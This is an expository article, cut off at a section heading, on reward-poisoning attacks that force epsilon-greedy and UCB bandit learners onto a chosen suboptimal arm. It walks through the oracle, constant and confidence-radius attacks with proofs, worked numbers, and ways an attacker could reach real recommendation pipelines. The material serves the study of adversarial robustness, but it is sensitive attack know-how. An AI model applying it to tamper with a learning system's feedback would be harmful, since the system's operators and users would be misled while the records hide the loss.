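# Online reward poisoning that forces UCB and epsilon-greedy bandits onto a target arm

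## How do UCB and epsilon-greedy choose arms, and what can the attacker change?

Online reward poisoning is an attack on an algorithm that learns from the payoffs of its own choices. The attacker alters payoffs as they arrive to steer later choices. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy payoff. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed the first attack on two popular bandit algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound), that works without advance knowledge of how good the options are. The attack makes both algorithms choose an inferior option in almost every round, while the total alteration grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

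### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and has to find the best one while spending money on them. A news website, one of the running examples in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), has the same problem. When a visitor arrives, the site picks one article to show and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

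In the standard version there are K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is the horizon. Choosing an arm once is a pull. Each pull of arm i yields a random reward from a fixed distribution with mean $\mu_i$, and the learner does not know these means. For clicks, the mean is simply the article's click-through rate. Take a site with three articles whose true click rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. (Real rates are far lower; these keep the arithmetic short.)

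The learner observes a reward only for the arm it pulled. If the site always shows article 1, it learns nothing about article 2, so in some rounds it has to show articles that look worse to find out whether they are. Those rounds are called exploration, and rounds in which the learner pulls the arm that looks best so far are called exploitation. Every bandit algorithm is a way of dividing rounds between the two.

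How much exploration a learner needs depends on how noisy the rewards are. The attack papers assume sub-Gaussian rewards, which means that large deviations from the mean are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve of a certain width. Formally, a reward X with mean $\mu$ is sub-Gaussian with noise level $\sigma$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mu)} \le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

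The average of N independent rewards therefore differs from the true mean by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Any reward between 0 and 1, such as a click, satisfies the condition with $\sigma = 1/2$. After 400 pulls of one article, the probability that the observed click rate is off by 0.1 or more is below one in a thousand.

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Write $\mu^*$ for the highest mean and $I_t$ for the arm pulled in round t. The regret after T rounds is

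$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\right)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\mu^*-\mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)],$$

where $N_i(T)$ is the number of pulls of arm i. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this quantity pseudo-regret, because it compares true means and ignores the luck of individual draws. On the news site each pull of article 2 adds 0.1 to the regret and each pull of article 3 adds 0.2. A site that picked articles at random would lose about 100,000 clicks in a million rounds.

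### The two selection rules

Epsilon-greedy begins by pulling each arm once. In every later round t it flips a biased coin. With probability $\epsilon_t$ it explores, drawing one of the K arms uniformly at random; otherwise it exploits, taking the arm with the highest average reward so far. The attack papers mostly use the schedule

$$\epsilon_t=\min\{1,\;cK/t\}$$

for some constant c > 0. The decay matters. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a constant exploration probability makes regret grow in proportion to T, since the learner never stops wasting the same share of its rounds. Letting the probability fall like 1/t brings regret down to the order of log T (logarithms here are natural).

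UCB does without the coin. After pulling each arm once, it computes an index for every arm and pulls the arm whose index is highest. In round t the index of arm i is

$$u_i(t)=\hat\mu_i(t-1)+b_i(t),\qquad\text{with}\quad b_i(t)=3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/N_i(t-1)}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i(t-1)$ and $N_i(t-1)$ are the arm's average reward and number of pulls up to the previous round. The term $b_i(t)$ is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly while the learner pulls other arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey gives a general bonus for sub-Gaussian rewards, $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\alpha\log t/N}$, where $\alpha$ is a free parameter. Jun and colleagues set $\alpha = 4.5$, which gives $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$. For clicks, this is $1.5\sqrt{\log t/N}$, slightly wider than the $\sqrt{2\log t/N}$ in Auer and colleagues' original UCB1.

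Suppose the news site has completed 100 rounds and round 101 is about to start. Article 3 has had some bad luck so far.

| Article | Pulls | Clicks | Average | UCB bonus | UCB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

Epsilon-greedy with c = 5 explores in this round with probability 15/101, or about 15%. When it explores, it picks each article with equal probability, so articles 2 and 3 each have about a 5% chance of being chosen. Article 1, which has the highest average, gets the remaining 90%.

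UCB pulls article 2 because article 1, despite its better record, has only a small bonus left after 60 pulls. If the visitor clicks, article 2's index rises to 1.06 and UCB shows it again in round 102. If not, the index drops to 1.02, just below article 3's 1.03, and UCB shows article 3 instead.

### Why inferior arms get only about log T pulls

Suppose that every arm's average lies within one bonus of its true mean. The best arm's index is then at least $\mu^*$, while an inferior arm's index is at most $\mu_i$ plus two bonuses. The inferior arm can therefore win only as long as two bonuses cover its shortfall $\mu^*-\mu_i$. Solving for the number of pulls gives

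$$N_i \le \frac{36\,\sigma^2\log T}{(\mu^*-\mu_i)^2}.$$

An arm's average sometimes differs from its true mean by more than one bonus, but this is rare enough to add fewer than two expected pulls per arm. Over a million rounds, the news site would pull article 2 at most about 12,400 times and article 3 at most about 3,100 times, and would lose fewer than 1,900 clicks in expectation.

The actual numbers of pulls can be much smaller, but they must still grow with log T. Lai and Robbins proved this lower bound in 1985 for any algorithm that performs well on every set of click rates. A learner that rarely pulled article 2 could not tell whether article 2 was the best, and it would do badly if it was. Over a million rounds, the bound is roughly 690 pulls of article 2 and 170 of article 3, though these figures are only the leading terms because the bound is asymptotic.

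Epsilon-greedy explores each arm with probability c/t in round t, which adds up to about c log T exploration pulls per arm over T rounds. Exploitation also has to settle on the right arm, and this requires a large enough constant. Auer and colleagues write the schedule as $cK/(d^2t)$, where d is at most the shortfall of the second-best arm, and their logarithmic guarantee requires c to be above about 5. On the news site d could be at most 0.1, so the site would have to show articles purely at random for the first 1,500 rounds or so. The attack papers fold $1/d^2$ into their c, so the value c = 5 in the worked round is much too small for the guarantee, though it still illustrates the mechanics.

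### The attack protocol

Jun and colleagues add an attacker to this setting. The attacker wants the learner to pull a particular suboptimal arm, called the target arm and numbered K. All the others are non-target arms. In the news site example, the target is article 3. Each round then has four steps.

1. The learner chooses an arm $I_t$.
2. The world draws a pre-attack reward $r_t^0$ from that arm's distribution.
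3. The attacker sees both $I_t$ and $r_t^0$ and decides on a perturbation $\alpha_t$, which may be zero.
4. The attacker passes on the difference, $r_t^0-\alpha_t$. This post-attack reward, written $r_t$, is all that the learner sees.

A positive perturbation makes the arm look worse, and a negative one makes it look better. The learner does not know that the attacker exists. The learner and the attacker both know $\sigma$ but not the true means, and the attacker can record all past arms and rewards. A strong attacker sees the arm and the reward before acting, while a weak attacker must fix the perturbations before the learner chooses.

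Both selection rules use rewards only through each arm's average, and the attacker can change only the average of the arm the learner has just pulled. If that arm now has N pulls, perturbing the reward by $\alpha$ moves its average by $\alpha/N$. The attacker cannot choose the arm or change the round number, the pull counts, the size of UCB's bonus, or the random draw that decides whether epsilon-greedy explores.

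A perturbation of one unit can be enough to change UCB's next choice. In round 101, UCB shows article 2. Suppose the visitor clicks and the attacker subtracts 1 from the reward, so the learner records no click. Article 2's average is then 1/26 lower than it should be, and UCB shows article 3 in round 102 instead of showing article 2 again.

Against epsilon-greedy, the same late start requires large perturbations. To make article 3 the greedy choice, the attacker has to push the averages of both other articles below 0.20. This takes a perturbation of more than 17.8 at the next pull of article 1 (18.8 if the visitor clicked) and more than 4.8 at the next pull of article 2 (5.8 if the visitor clicked). The learner would have to accept a reward of about minus 18 for a single page view. Jun and colleagues place no upper limit on perturbations, so their model permits this, but a click log that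 accepts only zeros and ones would not.

The attack cost is the sum of the absolute perturbations,

$$C(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\alpha_t|.$$

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as successful if the learner pulls the target arm in $T-o(T)$ rounds and the attack cost is $o(T)$, where $o(T)$ is any quantity whose ratio to $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Jun and colleagues define success by the number of pulls alone, in expectation or with high probability, and treat the cost as something to minimise. Both definitions describe growth rates, so they do not specify the number of target-arm pulls or the attack cost at any particular horizon.

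Regret is still calculated from the true means, because the attacker changes only the rewards the algorithm observes. When the attacker turns a click into a zero, the visitor has still read the article. The older adversarial bandit problem is different. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate it with a rigged casino, where the owner sets the payoffs, possibly out of malice, but the gambler keeps whatever the machine pays. Under a successful poisoning attack, the news site shows article 3 almost all the time and loses 0.2 clicks per round, or close to 200,000 in a million rounds, compared with fewer than 1,900 under UCB without an attacker. The site's own records would not reveal the loss, because they contain the altered rewards.

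### Where an attacker could get such access

Bandit algorithms began as a way to give fewer patients the worse treatment in medical trials. Most modern uses are on the web, where they choose advertisements, search results and news. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested such algorithms on more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo's front page, with articles as arms and clicks as rewards. Jun and colleagues describe possible harms in both news and medicine. An attacker could show readers of one political leaning articles that reinforce or change their opinions, or keep an important article from them. In a clinical trial, an attacker could steer most patients toward a chosen treatment or mislead the researchers about whether it beats the control.

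Jun and colleagues argue that an attacker could gain access to the rewards because, in large systems, the component that picks the article is usually not the one that learns from the click. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system, Microsoft's Decision Service, which at the time ordered stories on the MSN homepage for tens of millions of users. The service logs each choice under a key, and the visitor's browser later sends the click separately with the same key. A component called the Join Service waits ten minutes, matches clicks to choices, and passes the pairs to the learner. Jun and colleagues argue that an attacker could intervene during the joining, or while the joined data travels to the module that updates the algorithm. At either point the attacker would see the chosen arm and its true reward, as the attack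 protocol requires. Some attacks might need less access. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording a default reward, such as 0, when no feedback arrives in time. With a default of 0, blocking a click report has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the reward.

All this is motivation, as Jun and colleagues report no case of anyone poisoning a deployed bandit, and their experiments are simulations. Zeng and colleagues consider the access these attacks need unrealistic because nobody can keep overwriting the genuine ratings of thousands of restaurant customers. They think fake accounts or click fraud are more likely. Their objection is convincing for an outsider who can reach the system only as a user, but less so for an insider or an intruder who already controls part of the pipeline.

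The MSN system also differed from the textbook learner in ways that matter to an attacker. It took the visitor's location and reading history into account, and it updated its model every five minutes instead of after every click. Its exploration probability stayed at 33% instead of decaying. About a third of its choices were therefore random regardless of the rewards, so altering rewards could not have met the definition of a successful attack. The other two thirds depended on the recorded clicks.

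## Why is a small total perturbation enough to redirect a good learner?

An attacker who knew the true means could redirect a good learner with one fixed rule: whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, subtract enough to bring that arm's mean slightly below the target's. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. It is impractical, since an attacker almost never knows the means, but it explains why poisoning is cheap, and they use it as the baseline for their practical attacks. The attacker picks a margin $\xi>0$ and sets

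$$\alpha_t=\begin{cases}\max\{\mu_i-\mu_K+\xi,\;0\} & \text{if the learner pulls arm } i\neq K,\\ 0 & \text{if the learner pulls the target.}\end{cases}$$

Arms that already lie at least $\xi$ below the target need no perturbation, hence the maximum with zero.

An attacker targets arm 3 of a bandit whose three arms have means 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. To leave a margin of 0.1 below arm 3, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward of arm 1 and 0.2 from every reward of arm 2. Both arms now have a mean of 0.4, so arm 3 is the best.

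### The altered problem

The learner observes only the rewards of the arms it pulls, and these look exactly as they would if the arms had means of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Ma and Zhou (2023) make the same observation in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* about learners that face arbitrary losses instead of random rewards. Running an algorithm under an attack planned in advance is equivalent to running it in an environment that produces the altered losses. Any regret guarantee the algorithm has therefore applies to the altered environment and limits how often the learner can pull arms other than the target.

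The proof that the oracle attack succeeds takes only a few lines. Suppose that on any set of arms the learner's regret is at most $B\log T$ for large T, where B may depend on the means but not on T. In the altered problem every non-target arm lies at least $\xi$ below the target, so each non-target pull adds at least $\xi$ to the regret. Hence

$$\xi\sum_{i<K}\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]\le B\log T,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[N_K(T)]\ge T-\frac{B}{\xi}\log T.$$

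The attacker pays only when the learner pulls a non-target arm. Write $\Delta_i=\max\{\mu_i-\mu_K,0\}$ for the gap of arm i. No single perturbation exceeds the largest gap plus the margin, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C(T)]\le\Big(\max_i\Delta_i+\xi\Big)\frac{B}{\xi}\log T.$$

This is Proposition 1 of Jun and colleagues, except that they add up the cost arm by arm.

For UCB, the constants come from the logarithmic bound on pulls of an inferior arm, with $\xi$ as the shortfall. If the noise level is 0.1, the version in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi limits arms 1 and 2 to about 499 pulls each, in expectation, over a million rounds. Arm 3 gets the remaining 999,000 or so, whereas without an attacker it would get at most 33. The attacker changes rewards by at most about 350 in total, and the learner loses almost 400,000 in true reward. The learner's regret is only about 100 when measured in the altered means,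 so the algorithm is working as designed.

The total perturbation grows with log T, so extending the horizon from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles the bound. Short horizons favour the attacker less. Over a thousand rounds, the same bound permits about 500 non-target pulls, half of all rounds.

The learner's regret guarantee has to hold for the altered problem as well as the original one. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) therefore assumes logarithmic regret on every possible set of means. UCB meets this condition because subtracting a constant from an arm's rewards shifts its mean without changing its noise level. Epsilon-greedy meets it only if its exploration schedule suits the altered gaps. A schedule tuned to gaps of at least 0.1 has no logarithmic guarantee when the attacker's margin puts the target only 0.02 ahead. The attacker can avoid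 this by choosing a larger margin.

The argument also works for learners whose regret grows faster than logarithmically. Ma and Zhou consider losses between 0 and 1, and an attacker who reports a loss of 1 for every non-target arm and leaves the target's loss alone. Suppose the target's loss is always at least $\rho$ below 1, and the learner's regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^a$ for some $a$ between 1/2 and 1. Then the expected number of non-target pulls and the expected total perturbation are both at most $MT^a/\rho$, where $M$ is a constant that depends on the learner. This bound grows more slowly when $a$ is smaller, so, as Ma and Zhou point out, a learner with a better regret rate is easier to attack.

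### Lowering the other arms or raising the target

The attacker could also make arm 3 the best by adding 0.5 to each of its rewards, which would give altered means of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. The learner would again settle on arm 3, but the attacker would have to alter the reward every time the learner pulled it. Over a million rounds, the total perturbation would be nearly 500,000, compared with at most 350 for lowering the rewards of the other two arms.

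An attacker who lowers the rewards of the non-target arms has fewer pulls to perturb as the learner shifts to the target. If the attacker instead raises the target's rewards, it must perturb almost every pull, so the total perturbation grows linearly in T however small the perturbation per pull. Raising the target therefore does not count as a success under the definition that Zeng and colleagues use. Simulations by Jun and colleagues, with both epsilon-greedy and UCB, also show total perturbation growing logarithmically in the first case and linearly in the second.

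### Subtracting the same amount from every other arm

An attacker who does not know the means might guess a fixed amount A and subtract it from every non-target reward, which Jun and colleagues call the heuristic constant attack. The attack works if A exceeds the largest gap and fails if A is below it. In the example, the gaps are 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.1 for arm 2, so A must be above 0.4. The table compares the attacks against UCB over a million rounds with a noise level of 0.1.

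| Attack | Altered means of arms 1, 2, 3 | Arm pulled most | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle, margin 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 3 | at most about 350 |
| Add 0.5 to the target | 0.9, 0.6, 1.0 | 3 | nearly 500,000 |
| Constant, A = 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 3 | at most about 266 |
| Constant, A = 0.2 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 | 1 | nearly 200,000 |

If the attacker guesses too low, the attack fails and the total perturbation is large. With A = 0.2, arm 1 remains the best, so the learner pulls it in almost every round and the attacker changes the reward by 0.2 each time. The total perturbation grows linearly in T, and the learner still pulls arm 3 only about log T times.

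At exactly A = 0.4, arms 1 and 3 tie. Liu and Shroff count this as a failure because the attacker keeps perturbing rewards when the learner pulls arm 1. That conclusion is a little too strong for learners in general. A regret bound does not restrict how a learner divides its pulls between two equally good arms, so it no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds, but it does not rule it out.

Guessing high is safer, but the attacker then subtracts more than necessary on each pull of an arm with a small gap. With A = 0.5, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from arm 2, when anything above 0.1 would be enough. This raises the total perturbation against epsilon-greedy, because once arm 3 is the greedy choice, the learner pulls arms 1 and 2 only when it explores, and it explores them equally often whatever their averages. For one pull of each, the constant attack subtracts 1.0 in total and the oracle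 attack with margin 0.1 subtracts 0.7, so the constant attack uses over 40% more perturbation.

Against UCB, the constant attack's bound in the table is lower, 266 against 350, because UCB pulls an arm far less often when it looks much worse than the target. Jun and colleagues describe the extra perturbation as unnecessary, which is true of each pull, but it can reduce the total.

Jun and colleagues tested the constant attack over 10,000 rounds on two arms with means 1 and 0 and a noise level of 0.1. The second arm was the target. They tried A = 1.2 and A = 0.8, one above and one below the gap of 1 between the means. With A = 1.2, both epsilon-greedy and UCB pulled the target in almost every round.

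Liu and Shroff let the attacker guess a separate constant for each arm. This can avoid subtracting more than necessary from arms with small gaps, but each guess must exceed its arm's gap. If the attacker subtracts 0.6 from arm 1 and only 0.05 from arm 2, the altered means are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.5, and the learner settles on arm 2 because its mean is still above the target's.

### Estimating the means and adding a safety margin

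The attacker sees each reward before altering it, so it can compute the pre-attack average $\hat\mu_i^0(t)$ of every arm as an estimate of that arm's true mean. Early averages are unreliable. If arm 1's first rewards happen to be low, the attacker will underestimate its gap and subtract too little. The attacker therefore needs to know how far each average could be from the true mean.

Jun and colleagues measure this with the confidence radius

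$$\beta(N)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(\pi^2KN^2/(3\delta)\big)}{N}},$$

where N is the number of pulls the average is based on and $\delta$ is the probability of error the attacker is willing to accept. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pre-attack average stays within its radius in every round:

$$|\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\mu_i|<\beta(N_i(t))\quad\text{for all arms } i \text{ and all rounds } t>K.$$

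They call this event E. When it holds, the rest of the analysis can treat the averages as accurate to within $\beta$.

The formula comes from dividing the error probability $\delta$ among all the averages that could go wrong. For one arm and one fixed N, the tail bound for sub-Gaussian averages, known as Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of an error of $\eta$ or more to $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. There are K arms and infinitely many values of N, so the attacker allots the average of N rewards from one arm an error probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2KN^2)$. Since $1+1/4+1/9+\dots=\pi^2/6$, these allotments add up to exactly $\delta$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one average goes wrong is no greater than their sum. Setting Hoeffding's limit equal to the allotment and solving for $\eta$ gives

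$$\frac{N\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}=\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta=\beta(N).$$

Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply to an arm's average reward here, because the learner decides how often to pull the arm partly by looking at its rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of an algorithm that pulls an arm twice, pulls it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then never returns to it. If the arm was pulled three times, its first two rewards must have been 0, so given that pull count they are no longer independent random draws.

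The textbook's solution is to imagine that each arm's rewards are all drawn in advance and written on a tape. Each time the learner pulls the arm, it reads the next cell. For any fixed N, the first N cells are independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. A union bound then covers all N at once, including whichever N the learner reaches. The attack cannot invalidate this argument, because it affects when the learner reads a cell but not the pre-attack reward in it.

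For two arms, a noise level of 0.1 and $\delta=0.025$, as in Jun and colleagues' simulations of the attack on epsilon-greedy,

$$\beta(1)=\sqrt{0.02\,\log\frac{2\pi^2}{0.075}}\approx\sqrt{0.02\times5.57}\approx0.33.$$

The radius falls to about 0.14 after 10 pulls, 0.054 after 100 and 0.020 after 1,000. Covering every arm and every N adds surprisingly little to the radius. Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a radius of 0.30 for a single average of one reward at the same error probability. The attacker does not need to know the horizon, because the allotments have a finite sum over all N.

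Liu and Shroff turn the radius into an attack that imitates the oracle. When the learner pulls arm i, the attacker subtracts

$$\max\{\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K^0(t)+\beta(N_i(t))+\beta(N_K(t)),\;0\}.$$

If event E holds, arm i's true mean is less than $\hat\mu_i^0(t)+\beta(N_i(t))$ and the target's is more than $\hat\mu_K^0(t)-\beta(N_K(t))$. So for any arm that has a higher true mean than the target, the perturbation exceeds the gap, but by at most twice the sum of the two radii.

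In the earlier example, the three arms have means 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the noise level is 0.1 and $\delta=0.025$. Suppose arm 2 has had 10 pulls and the target 100, and both averages equal the true means. The attacker then subtracts about 0.30 from arm 2, while the oracle would need to subtract only slightly more than 0.1. As the learner pulls the target more, the target's radius shrinks toward zero, but arm 2's shrinks slowly because the learner rarely pulls that arm under a successful attack.

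Unlike the oracle's perturbations, these change from round to round, so the altered arms no longer have fixed means, and regret guarantees that assume fixed means may not apply. For their two adaptive attacks, Jun and colleagues instead work directly with the selection rules of epsilon-greedy and UCB, and use $\beta$ to find a level below which the target's average is unlikely ever to fall. Zeng and colleagues use the same radius and also suppress non-target arms, but their attacker adds fake records instead of altering genuine rewards.

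## How does the attack on epsilon-greedy work?

In an exploitation round, epsilon-greedy pulls the arm with the highest average reward. An attacker who keeps the target's average above all the others therefore makes the learner pull the target in every exploitation round. This is the most an attacker can achieve, because the learner picks arms at random in exploration rounds, regardless of the averages. The attack that Jun and colleagues designed achieves this with probability at least $1-\delta$, without altering any of the target's rewards.

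### The perturbation formula

The attacker acts only when the learner pulls a non-target arm. If the learner pulls arm i in round t, the attacker makes sure that the arm's post-attack average ends the round no higher than a certain ceiling:

$$\hat\mu_i(t)\le\hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t)).$$

The ceiling is the target's current average minus two confidence radii. It is very low when the learner has pulled the target only a few times, and it rises toward the average as more pulls shrink the radius.

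The size of the perturbation follows from the way an average changes when a new reward comes in. After the pull, arm i has the average

$$\hat\mu_i(t)=\frac{\hat\mu_i(t-1)\,N_i(t-1)+r_t^0-\alpha_t}{N_i(t)}.$$

Requiring this to be no higher than the ceiling and solving for the smallest $\alpha_t$ that is not negative gives

$$\alpha_t=\Big[\hat\mu_i(t-1)\,N_i(t-1)+r_t^0-\big(\hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t))\big)N_i(t)\Big]_+,$$

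where $[z]_+$ means z or zero, whichever is larger. The first two terms add up to the total reward on record for arm i, counting the new reward at its true value. The last term is the highest total the arm can have without its average exceeding the ceiling. The attacker removes the excess, if there is any.

The recorded total already includes earlier perturbations. If those subtracted more than is now needed, the surplus reduces the next perturbation, possibly to zero.

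The attacker can compute the formula from the arms and rewards it has seen, the noise level $\sigma$, the number of arms and its own choice of $\delta$. The formula does not include the exploration probability $\epsilon_t$, and the attacker does not need to know whether the learner was exploring or exploiting when it pulled the arm.

The attack starts in the first rounds, when each arm's average comes from one or two rewards and is easy to change. Starting early avoids the very large perturbations that the late start on the news site required.

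### Why the target wins every exploitation round

The proof assumes event E, in which every pre-attack average stays within its confidence radius. This event has probability at least $1-\delta$. The rest of the proof is deterministic, using induction over the rounds to show that from round K on, the target's average is higher than every other arm's at the end of each round.

The learner pulls the target in round 1 and the other arms in rounds 2 to K. After each pull of another arm, the attacker lowers that arm's average to at least $2\beta(1)$ below the target's only reward so far. The claim therefore holds at the end of round K.

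Now suppose the target arm has the highest average at the end of round t − 1. If the learner pulls a non-target arm in round t, it must be exploring, since it would have pulled the target in an exploitation round. Only that arm's average changes, and the attacker brings it down to the ceiling or lower, so the target still has the highest average.

The remaining possibility is that the learner pulls the target, either because it is exploiting or because the random draw happened to land there. The attacker leaves the reward alone. The other averages stay where they are, but the target's average moves and may fall. For any other arm i, let s be the last round in which the learner pulled it. Then

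$$\hat\mu_K(t)>\mu_K-\beta(N_K(t))>\mu_K-\beta(N_K(s))>\hat\mu_K(s)-2\beta(N_K(s))\ge\hat\mu_i(s)=\hat\mu_i(t).$$

The first inequality follows from event E in round t. The second holds because the target has more pulls in round t than in round s, and every additional pull shrinks the radius when $\delta$ is at most 1/2 and there are at least two arms. The third follows from event E in round s, when the target's average was less than one radius above its true mean. The last inequality is the ceiling that the attacker enforced in round s, and arm i's average has not changed since. So the target is still ahead at the end of round t, which completes the induction.

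The chain also explains the factor 2. When the attacker sets the ceiling, the target's average may by chance be almost one radius above its true mean, and later it may be almost one radius below it. The average can therefore fall by almost two radii between the two rounds. The attacker has to allow for this drop in advance because it cannot lower arm i's average again until the learner next pulls that arm.

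If the attacker kept the other arm's average only just below the target's, a low reward from the target could put the other arm ahead. Suppose the target's only reward so far is 0.05 and the attacker lowers the other arm's average to 0.04. If the target's next reward is −0.05, its average drops to 0 and the learner exploits the other arm. The attacker could lower that arm's average again after the pull, but the learner would already have spent an exploitation round on it.

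### A worked example

In an example with two arms and a noise level of 0.1, arm 1 has mean 0.1 and the target, arm 2, has mean 0, so the gap is 0.1. The attacker accepts an error probability of $\delta=0.025$, which makes $\beta(1)$ about 0.334.

The learner pulls the target first and receives 0.05. It then pulls arm 1, which would pay 0.12. The ceiling is $0.05-2\times0.334\approx-0.618$, so the attacker subtracts

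$$0.12-(-0.618)\approx0.74.$$

The learner records a reward of −0.618 for arm 1. The perturbation is 0.74, more than seven times the gap. Nearly all of it (0.67) accounts for uncertainty about the target arm, which has been pulled only once.

Suppose the learner next pulls arm 1 after 100 pulls of the target, whose average is now 0. The radius has shrunk to 0.054 and the ceiling has risen to −0.109. If arm 1 gives a reward of 0.1, its recorded average becomes $(-0.618+0.1)/2\approx-0.259$, far below the ceiling, so the attacker subtracts nothing. The attacker would need to perturb the reward only if it exceeded 0.40, three noise levels above arm 1's mean.

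The table continues the example, with arm 1 giving a reward of exactly 0.1 on each pull and the target's average staying at 0. It leaves out the fourth and fifth pulls, which need no perturbation.

| Pull of arm 1 | Target pulls so far | Ceiling | Arm 1's average before any perturbation | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | −0.618 | 0.120 | 0.74 |
| 2nd | 100 | −0.109 | −0.259 | 0 |
| 3rd | 1,000 | −0.039 | −0.139 | 0 |
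| 6th | 10,000 | −0.014 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 7th | 100,000 | −0.005 | −0.003 | 0.016 |

The first perturbation is enough for six pulls, and the seventh needs only a tiny correction. But if the second pull of arm 1 had come after only two pulls of the target, the radius would still have been 0.264 and the attacker would have had to subtract another 0.54.

### The cost per arm

Individual perturbations are irregular, but their sum is simple. The recorded total for arm i equals its true total minus all earlier perturbations. Substituting this into the formula for $\alpha_t$, in a round where the attacker does perturb arm i, and moving the earlier perturbations to the left gives

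$$\sum_{s\le t,\;I_s=i}\alpha_s=N_i(t)\Big(\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K(t)+2\beta(N_K(t))\Big).$$

The total depends only on where things stand at the latest perturbation, however the attacker got there. The term in brackets is the average cost per pull. Under event E, arm i's pre-attack average is less than $\mu_i+\beta(N_i(t))$ and the target's is more than $\mu_K-\beta(N_K(t))$, so

$$\sum_{s\le t,\;I_s=i}\alpha_s<\big(\Delta_i+\beta(N_i(t))+3\beta(N_K(t))\big)N_i(t).$$

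Each pull of arm i therefore costs its gap plus an allowance for noise, and the allowance shrinks as the pull counts grow.

Jun and colleagues state this bound for every round t, but their proof covers only rounds in which the attacker perturbs arm i. Between those rounds, the right-hand side can fall as the target collects pulls, while the total perturbation already applied stays the same. In the worked example, just before the second pull of arm 1, the bound is $0.1+0.334+3\times0.054\approx0.60$, but the total perturbation is already 0.74. Evaluating the bound at the arm's most recent perturbation fixes this. The fix changes some constants below but not the rate at which the total perturbation grows.

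### How often the learner explores

Under the attack, the learner pulls non-target arms only when it explores, apart from the one initial pull of each. In round t it explores with probability $\epsilon_t$ and then picks arm i with probability 1/K. If S is the sum of the exploration probabilities over all T rounds, the expected number of exploration pulls of arm i is therefore S/K. These draws are independent of each other and of the rewards. A standard concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every non-target arm has fewer than

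$$\tilde N(T)=\frac SK+\sqrt{\frac{3S}{K}\log\frac K\delta}$$

pulls, and the target has more than

$$\tilde N_K(T)=T-S-\sqrt{3S\log\frac K\delta}.$$

This form of the inequality requires S to be at least $\frac{K}{e-2}\log(K/\delta)$, which takes about 112,000 rounds with two arms, $\delta=0.025$ and $\epsilon_t=1/t$. For shorter horizons, Jun and colleagues give a slightly looser upper bound without this condition. Zeng and colleagues bound the same exploration pulls for their fake-data attack with Bernstein's inequality, which works at any horizon and gives almost the same number. In this two-arm case with a million rounds, their bound for arm 1 is 16.6 pulls, compared with 16.9 from the formula above.

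Theorem 1 of Jun and colleagues combines the two parts. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learner pulls the target at least $\tilde N_K(T)$ times, and the attack cost is less than

$$\Big(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\Big)\tilde N(T)+(K-1)\Big(\tilde N(T)\,\beta(\tilde N(T))+3\tilde N(T)\,\beta(\tilde N_K(T))\Big).$$

The probability is $1-2\delta$ because event E and the bound on the exploration counts can each fail with probability $\delta$. The last term uses the target's pull count at the horizon, so it has the same error as the per-arm bound. Replacing $\beta(\tilde N_K(T))$ with the larger $\beta(\tilde N(T))$ is valid if, at the last perturbation of each arm, the target had been pulled at least as many times as that arm.

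In the two-arm example with $\epsilon_t=1/t$ and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees more than 999,970 pulls of the target with probability at least 95%. The published bound on the total perturbation is about 3.7, and the safer version is about 9.5. Both bounds are loose, because a first perturbation of 0.74 can be enough for six pulls of arm 1.

### Why the cost grows with log T

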